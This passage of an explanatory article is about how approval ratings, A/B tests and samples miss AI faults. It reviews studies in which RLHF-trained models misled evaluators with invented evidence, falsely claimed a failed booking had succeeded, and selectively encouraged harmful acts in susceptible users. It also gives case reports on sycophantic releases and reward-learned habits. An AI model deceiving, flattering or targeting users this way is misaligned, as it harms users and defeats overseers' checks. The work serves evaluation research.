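| Wrong and not approved | 30 | 17 |
| All correct answers | 50 | 50 |
| All approved answers | 60 | 75 |

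If *a* is the assistant's accuracy,

approval rate = a × (share of correct answers approved) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers approved)

Approval rose by 15 points while accuracy stayed flat, mostly because customers accepted 66% of the wrong answers instead of 40%. Customers who trust the answers they like are worse off, since 44% of the answers they approve are wrong, up from 33%. The shop sees only the approval rate, but an experimenter who knows the right answers can measure every term in the formula.

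### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured these terms on two tasks. In the reading task, one model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In the programming task, another had to write programs that each passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. Both models had 7 billion parameters and are long obsolete, so the figures don't describe today's assistants.

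The team trained the reading model against two reward models, one built from people's judgments of such arguments and one from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

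| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Accuracy hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reproduces part of the result, reports a fall of 1.8 points for the model trained on Arena votes. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so the evaluators had not become careless.

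The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, so evaluators could tell something was wrong. After RLHF, it argued consistently and invented more believable evidence, such as statistics and quotations. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on three to five tests of their own, and the programs often passed all of them. In one example, the RLHF model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%, but the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test while the RLHF model's did not.

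These results undermine any live metric that depends on an answer looking right, including thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side choices and a low retry rate. They also cast doubt on spot checks by staff, who have the same few minutes and the same habits as the participants in these experiments.

The three-minute limit probably exaggerates the effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read, so nobody could check an argument properly within the limit. An expert with several hours would do better, but ordinary users may do worse. Wen and colleagues point out that crowd ratings often come from untrained people who spend about a minute on each.

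### A fault in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection, about the training, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the reading model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story at all, so it could not check whether an answer was correct. When they reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and made up arguments for it.

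They then repaired the setup that used Arena votes, one of the three. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, the opposite of the original result. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, which suggests that the missing text was the main obstacle. But even with the shortened stories, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on the older model or how it answered.

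Wen told the critics that withholding the story from the reward model was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information, and that the original paper never mentions the choice. The critics seem right that the experiment does not represent a well-built RLHF system. Carroll also co-led the study of user feedback described below, so he is hardly a sceptic about the general danger.

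The criticism does not refute the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever the reason training had that effect. The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining errors were also more convincing. They also did not retrain the programming model, but they found that its training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

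The flawed setup also resembles some real ones. The shop's customers do not know its returns policy when they rate the answers, so a reward model trained on their ratings lacks the information needed to check those answers, as Wen's does. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about tasks where the people or models giving the reward cannot check the answer than about coding or arithmetic, where they can.

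### Harm aimed at the users who reward it

Users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, while paid raters usually reveal nothing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to use this information. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from that year, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

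In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a flight and its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted it. After training, the assistant claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In the scenario most relevant to live testing, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The researchers made 2% of the users gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The trained model encouraged the 2% and kept giving everyone else sensible advice, because this earned the most approval. It identified the susceptible users from background details in the prompt, even when the prompt did not call them gullible.

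An average hides this almost completely. Suppose approval among the susceptible 2% of users rises from 40% to 90%, while the others still approve of 70% of replies. Overall approval rises by one percentage point. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, about 34,000 independent ratings per group would be enough to detect this rise, and the developer would count it as a small success. Retention and conversation length could mislead in the same way. Meta used real users to test a chatbot trained on heart reactions, but it reported averages of this kind.

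Standard offline tests also failed to detect the fault. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The prompts in those benchmarks did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. A more promising test is to send the model pairs of requests that differ only in what they reveal about the user, and compare the replies.

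Williams and colleagues tried two remedies during training. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the data, barely reduced the harm but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario it stopped the lies, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder for a grader to classify as a fault. For example, it asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

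The model's reasoning was no more reliable as a guide. When the researchers had it reason privately before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A grader that reads the reasoning to tell lies from honest mistakes could easily accept that justification.

The study's obvious weakness is that the researchers designed its simulated users. They concede that one scenario, in which users enjoy the harmful act and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic. Susceptible users made up 2% of the therapy scenario, but every conversation there was about a harmful wish. They would be a far smaller share of ordinary traffic, and other rewards for safety and accuracy would counteract the effect of their approval. The study is good evidence that training on user approval can produce targeted harm and that averages would not reveal it, but it does not estimate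 how often this happens in real products. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, whose training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, shows at least that the underlying problem also occurs outside simulations.

### People who like being told they are right

Simulated users cannot show how real people react to flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on this with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added another 801 participants.

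The researchers first measured how often models take the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and others now out of date, sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

In the experiments, participants either imagined themselves in such a dispute and read one reply, or discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. They were randomly assigned to receive replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed participants' answers on seven-point scales.

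| Measure | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants therefore gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to repair the relationship. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing replies.

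Changing the tone from neutral to warm made no significant difference to these judgments. Participants trusted a reply more when told that a person had written it, but it didn't influence their judgments more. Correcting for tone or formatting, as Arena's style control does, would therefore probably leave much of this bias in place. Stanford University (2026) reports that the models rarely told users outright that they were right. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and a model replied that this seemed "to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship, wording that many people would take for impartial analysis.

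The findings undermine satisfaction surveys, quality ratings and questions about whether a user would come back as measures of quality. They are less direct evidence about retention, because participants stated an intention after one session and nobody checked whether they returned. None of the experiments trained a model, so the link to RLHF comes from other work. For example, *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

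The harm may be smaller than these results suggest, for two reasons. In the live chats, nobody heard the other side of the conflict, so some participants who became surer that they were right may have been right. The experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval, with no neutral reply, so part of each difference may come from people disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues say they left out neutral replies because participants often read them as agreement.

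Researchers also dispute how much a model should agree. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng, accepts that the experiments establish cause and effect but questions their method and interpretation. In their response, Cheng's team concedes that any single human standard is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. The lack of a perfect standard matters more for the claim that models agree too much than for the finding that ratings rose with agreement, which doesn't depend on how much agreement is right.

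### Newer experiments with a neutral option

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), five hundred people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A side-by-side choice can therefore reflect how well the user felt understood. About 45% chose a different chatbot, so a preference for flattery is common but far from universal.

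*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used a much more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, and changed its behaviour through standing instructions. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while a fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer on a test of common misconceptions, the version told to prioritise accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

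About 200 people then discussed political questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to improve two emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary model, which suggests that more flattery doesn't always earn more approval. The ordinary model may already agree enough to satisfy most people.

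The version of the chatbot people used made no significant difference to the quality of their finished emails or to how often they changed their opinions. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed moderate effects. Taken at face value, the email result means that the developer could learn nothing about the quality of the work from users' satisfaction, which is a milder problem than satisfaction rising as quality falls. It also suggests that the harm Cheng's team found depends on the task. An email has a clear purpose, and a chatbot that only gives feedback can do limited damage, whereas someone in a quarrel may act on a mistaken view of the dispute.

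Conversation length is also a poor sign of quality. Moore and colleagues found in *Characterizing the spiral* that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. This is a correlation, and deluded users may simply write more, but length would be misleading in either case.

### Getting better feedback

Users' ratings are still useful. Williams and colleagues point out that they cost nothing, arrive continuously and show what individual users need. A thumbs-down is especially informative when the user has just run some code and watched it fail. It is less useful as a training signal, because users in the booking scenario gave a thumbs-down to truthful answers. Developers can avoid much of the danger by treating a thumbs-down as a reason to read the conversation and leaving the score out of training.

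Waiting a week before asking for a rating should also help, as it would with the customer who wants to return the headphones. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a version of this for training that simulates what happens next before collecting feedback. However, delay works only if users eventually discover the fault. Someone who never apologises to a friend may never learn that an apology would have worked, and the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs showed no sign of discovering the error.

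Better judges can catch what users miss, if they have the necessary facts and time. When Wen's team rewarded a model for correct answers, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Such judges are expensive, and automated substitutes are unproven. Wen's team tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had detected deliberately planted sabotage almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with ordinary RLHF. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) proposes training models through debate when another AI supplies the feedback.

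Even with imperfect judges, a developer can find out whether approval has stopped tracking quality. The shop could take 500 questions about its own rules, collect the wrong answers that the old and new assistants give, and show them to people who don't know the rules. If these people accept 40% of the old assistant's wrong answers and 60% of the new one's, the shop should stop treating a rise in five-star ratings as evidence that the answers have improved.

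## Case reports: failures found after release

Users in a live test liked a new version of GPT-4o, but some of OpenAI's own testers felt that something was wrong with it. OpenAI trusted the users' approval and released the model in April 2025, then withdrew it within days. Its account of the episode is a case report, which reconstructs one failure after it reached the public. Such reports give details that averages leave out, such as which tests missed a fault and who noticed it first.

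### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, mostly to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the model's primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

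Changing the weights of the reward signals can make a flattering reply outscore an honest one, even if the individual scores stay the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has 20%, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

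New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) and their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Picking HH for these results further optimised for approval, on top of the new reward.

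The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in extravagant language. OpenAI launched it anyway because of positive signals from users. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day.

Users complained immediately. VentureBeat (2025) describes a widely shared post in which ChatGPT called a joke business idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised their clarity. Many of these users were deliberately testing the model with prompts that anyone at OpenAI could have tried before the launch. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began the rollback the next day.

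### What OpenAI did not measure, and what it discounted

The failure occurred partly because neither the required tests nor the A/B test tracked sycophancy. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so a way to measure it already existed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

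The failure was partly one of judgment, because people had noticed the fault before release. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the testers raised a problem that was not on their official list. The employees spoke anonymously, but OpenAI confirms that it launched the update despite its testers' doubts.

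A company can't hold back every update that feels slightly off to someone, so how much weight the testers' unease deserved depends partly on how often they had objected to updates that turned out well, which OpenAI does not report. But the A/B result was almost no evidence about whether HH was better or too flattering, because users would probably like it in either case. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting the metrics over the hands-on checks, and the weakness of the A/B evidence is a good reason to agree with him.

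The rollback also restored a version that was itself sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who report that this version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI said the restored version had more balanced behaviour. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. An A/B test between HH and GG could show only how much worse HH was, because such a test cannot detect a fault that both versions share.

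### What changed afterwards

OpenAI made behaviour problems grounds for blocking a launch and planned an alpha phase. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, test more thoroughly whether models follow its written rules, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can hardly check how much testers' opinions now count in launch decisions, but there is public evidence about several of the other promises.

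OpenAI added tests for sycophancy within months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model on a fixed set of conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies and found 69% less sycophancy among free users and 75% less among paying ones. This measurement from real use was missing in April. However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that graders recognise. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that subtler flattery is an improvement for now, but warns that it becomes more dangerous once people stop noticing it.

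Independent tests suggest that sycophancy has decreased but not disappeared. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o in the chat interface, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. *FIGS* (2026) tested newer models on 390 multi-turn cases. The published counts imply that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 54% of them and GPT-6 Astra 27%, although most of Astra's failures were mild. With a prompt that stressed facts, the rates fell to 7% and 3%. These rates come from a test set, so they do not measure how often the models flatter people in ordinary use.

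Evidence also suggests that a model's behaviour can now stop its release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what work it had done. In May 2025, by contrast, OpenAI used its results on deception mainly to track progress.

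OpenAI now discloses more about small updates too. On 29 October 2026 it changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes the safety document that OpenAI published the same day. The new version made more factual errors than the previous version on all six of OpenAI's measures, and its score on a mental-health benchmark fell from 51.7 to 48.7. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, and its release note gave no results for flattery, so users could not tell how much the update had reduced it.

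OpenAI still has a commercial incentive to keep users returning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says it tracks whether people return because that shows the product is useful, but daily return was also one of the measures on which HH had done best.

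### When the model is not at fault

A model's answers can get worse after release without any change to its training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers during August and September 2025 to three faults in the software and servers that run the model.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests went to servers configured for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. About 30% of users of the coding tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too.

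A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes discarded the most probable token when the system was choosing the next one. Anthropic had exposed this bug by removing an old workaround for a different problem, which it thought it had fixed.

Anthropic's benchmarks and its trial releases to small groups missed these failures, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still reach the right final answer. Users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations unless users had reported them.

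The rule of thumb for A/B tests shows why a small fault is hard to see in overall feedback. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 5% of normal answers and 10% of degraded ones.

| Comparison | Thumbs-down rates | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before the fault and with 0.8% of answers degraded | 5% and 5.04% | About 4.8 million |
| All traffic before the fault and with 16% degraded | 5% and 5.8% | About 13,000 |
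| Answers from the right and the wrong servers | 5% and 10% | About 440 |

The last comparison is by far the easiest, but someone has to think of sorting the feedback by server. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the live systems, which could detect such a fault without waiting for complaints.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a similar episode in spring 2026 to three product changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays, then reversed this on 7 April after users said Claude Code seemed less intelligent. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions, making Claude forgetful until a fix on 10 April. On 16 April, it instructed the model to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of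 tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The memory bug also got past code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only on internal servers, made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Testing by employees is therefore a poor check if they use a different version from the one the public uses. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public build.

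### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

A model can also become worse at handling risky messages as a conversation gets longer. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules. The company said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade over a long conversation.

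OpenAI published this in August 2025, citing recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. That month, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT had periodically suggested a crisis hotline to him but had also discouraged him from telling his family. Those conversations would have passed a test that checked only whether the model ever mentioned a hotline.

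An average can also hide this weakness. Suppose 1% of the conversations that mention suicide are very long, and the safeguards work in 80% of those and 99% of the rest. The overall success rate is 98.8%, close to the 99% for ordinary conversations, even though the safeguards fail 20 times as often in the very long ones. Developers need to report results by conversation length and test with whole conversations, for example by replaying real ones.

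OpenAI's statement establishes the weakness but gives no failure rate and no conversation length at which the problem begins. After an update in October 2025, the company reported that its model was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory helped test GPT-5 that month, praised its advice but told the New York Times that the model could not pick up harmful patterns over a long exchange. OpenAI was still working on this in May 2026, when it published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* to announce further changes.

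### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. This is the clearest published case of ordinary use exposing a habit that a model learned in training.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not investigate further until use rose more sharply with GPT-5.4 the following March.

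This time OpenAI broke down the goblin mentions by the personality ChatGPT users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses contained about 78 times as many on average as other responses did. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher.

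The habit spread beyond the personality that OpenAI had rewarded. During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI attributes this to reusing some of the model's own answers as examples for later training, which reinforced the habit. The evidence that the reward favoured goblins is strong, because OpenAI compared answers to identical tasks. The explanation of how they spread is plausible but less certain, because OpenAI does not report a training run that differed only in this reward.

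OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and employees who tried it in the coding tool Codex immediately noticed its references to goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these references. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a post of 28 April by the academic Ethan Mollick, who guessed from that instruction that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April.

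The mentions of goblins did little harm and were easy to trace by counting the word. The same process could spread a habit such as excessive agreement, which a keyword search would not find.

### Detection and rollback compared

| Case | What earlier tests showed | What revealed the fault | Time to detection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, 2025 | Good offline and A/B results; some testers uneasy | User complaints and internal monitoring | 2 days after full release | New instructions, then a rollback |
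| Claude's servers, 2025 | No clear fall in quality | Persistent user reports | About 3 weeks until an investigation | Fixes and rollbacks during September |
| Claude Code, 2026 | A slight loss from one change, none from the others | User reports | 4 to 34 days from each change to its reversal | Reversals and a bug fix |
| Long conversations, 2025 | Safeguards worked better in short exchanges | Learned over time; cases of users in crisis | Not published | Several updates, continuing into 2026 |
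| Goblins, 2025–26 | No failed evaluation | Remarks by users and employees, then word counts | Noticed soon after launch; explained months later | Reward removed and training data filtered |

OpenAI detected the GPT-4o fault fastest partly because it gave everyone the update within two days and the flattery appeared in many kinds of conversation. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people but also produced fewer complaints. Gradual release therefore works best when the developer compares users with and without the change, as in an A/B test, instead of waiting for total complaints to rise.

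Spacing out changes also helps. Anthropic's faults overlapped and affected different users on different dates, so the reports seemed contradictory. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with what it considered a routine change to its traffic that day.

A rollback is fast only if the developer has an earlier version without the fault. OpenAI could replace HH in a day, but the version it restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI had no earlier model whose safeguards were known to work in long conversations. New instructions are quicker to apply than a rollback, but VentureBeat reports that Joanne Jang, then head of OpenAI's tone team, called instructions too blunt to control subtle behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully.

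### What a published case can establish

One case is enough to show that a failure is possible. HH passed its offline evaluations and did well in tests with users, so good results on both kinds of test cannot guarantee acceptable behaviour. A detailed case can also show how a failure went undetected before release, which gives other developers something specific to check, such as whether their employees use the same version as their customers.

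Case reports cannot show how common failures are, because they include only faults that someone noticed and chose to publish. Suppose developers release models with 50 faults that annoy users and 50 that please them. The developers notice 90% of the annoying faults and 10% of the pleasing ones, and publish 40% of those they notice. The public then reads about 18 annoying faults and two pleasing ones, and might conclude that pleasing faults are rare.

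Companies also decide what to include in their own accounts, sometimes while facing legal action. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted five wrongful-death suits against OpenAI by November 2025. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that Arizona's attorney general sued the company in October 2026 for allegedly concealing features that make ChatGPT flatter users. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI was unusually frank about its decision to launch, but outside reporters had to reveal that the restored version had the same fault.

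The detection times in the table have the same bias. They come only from faults that someone eventually found, so they make detection look faster than it is. The flattering model in GG had been in use for about a month before OpenAI restored it to fix HH.

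## What sampling can and cannot rule out

Case reports cover only faults that someone noticed. If a developer reads a large random sample of conversations and doesn't find a particular fault, the fault may still exist, but a short calculation gives the highest rate at which it could plausibly occur without appearing in the sample.

### The rule of three

Suppose the shop's assistant threatens the customer in a share p of conversations. One random conversation is free of threats with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones are all free of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

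(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If staff read 3,000 conversations and find no threat, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations contain one. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a grader does the reading and staff only confirm its flags, the shop finds just a share r of the threats, where r is the grader's recall. The rate of threats it can find is rp, so the bound rises to

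p ≈ 3/(rn)

The last column of the table shows how many faults per day would occur in a service with a billion daily conversations if the true fault rate equaled the bound for a perfect grader.

| Random conversations, no fault found | Bound with a perfect grader | Bound with 50% recall | Possible faults per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 million |
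| 1 million | 3 per million | 6 per million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 per 10 million | 2 per 10 million | 100 |

Most published safety tests are near the top of this table. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to eight public sets of harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 such requests has a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. On the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, the chance is still 12%. A perfect score on the 520 prompts of AdvBench gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or 1 in 174, on the rate of harmful answers. A laboratory could easily publish that bound alongside its score.

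Many reports leave out what a reader needs to calculate it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% does not even establish that there were no failures unless the developer also gives the number of trials and the rounding rule. For example, four failures in 1,000 trials is a rate of 0.4%, which becomes 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent.

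The trials must also be independent and drawn from the use in question. One OpenAI result in that audit came from repeated attempts at a single task, which is good evidence about that task but weak evidence about others. Trials also stop being independent when an agent's memory or tools link one task to the next. An agent that saves a wrong returns policy in its notes, for example, may repeat the error in later tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing the next n independent tasks without failure, and excludes such agents.

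### Once in 10 million conversations

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a random sample of a million contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would occur about 100 times a day, or once every 14 minutes, in a service with a billion daily conversations. A developer could find no cases in simulation and still see the first one soon after releasing the model.

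If the true rate is one in ten million conversations, a sample of one million can only give an estimate of zero or an estimate at least ten times too high, because even a single case gives a rate of one in a million. The developer needs about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

The daily total also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries, as above, for each of three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also counts gibberish and any answer to a prompt the model should have refused.

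### The detection threshold in OpenAI's study

The rule of three assumes the grader knows what to look for. When Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.4's live conversations for new kinds of fault, they had to work out how common such a fault would need to be for their audit to find it.

They had a sample of about 700,000 items from the second and third weeks after release. An audit may not recognise a pattern from a single case, so they required at least 10. They allowed for up to 10 new kinds of fault and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold θ is the lowest rate that satisfies

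P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000, at rate θ) ≤ 0.05/10

The threshold for detecting an unknown fault is about 2.9 per 100,000 turns, a rate at which the sample would contain 20 cases on average. An average of 10 would not be enough, because the sample would then contain fewer than 10 cases 46% of the time. With a known fault and a perfect grader, the rule of three gives a threshold of 0.43 per 100,000, so searching for unknown faults makes the threshold almost seven times as high. At a billion turns a day, a fault just below the higher threshold would still occur nearly 29,000 times daily.

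The calculation assumes that the audit recognises every new fault that appears 10 times or more. If it recognised each one only 90% of the time, and there were 10 such faults at the threshold, the chance of missing at least one would be about 67% instead of 5%. The main support for the assumption is that the audit found calculator hacking in hindsight, so its clean result for GPT-5.4 is good evidence only against new faults that are both common and easy to recognise.

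### Reaching further by weighting the sample

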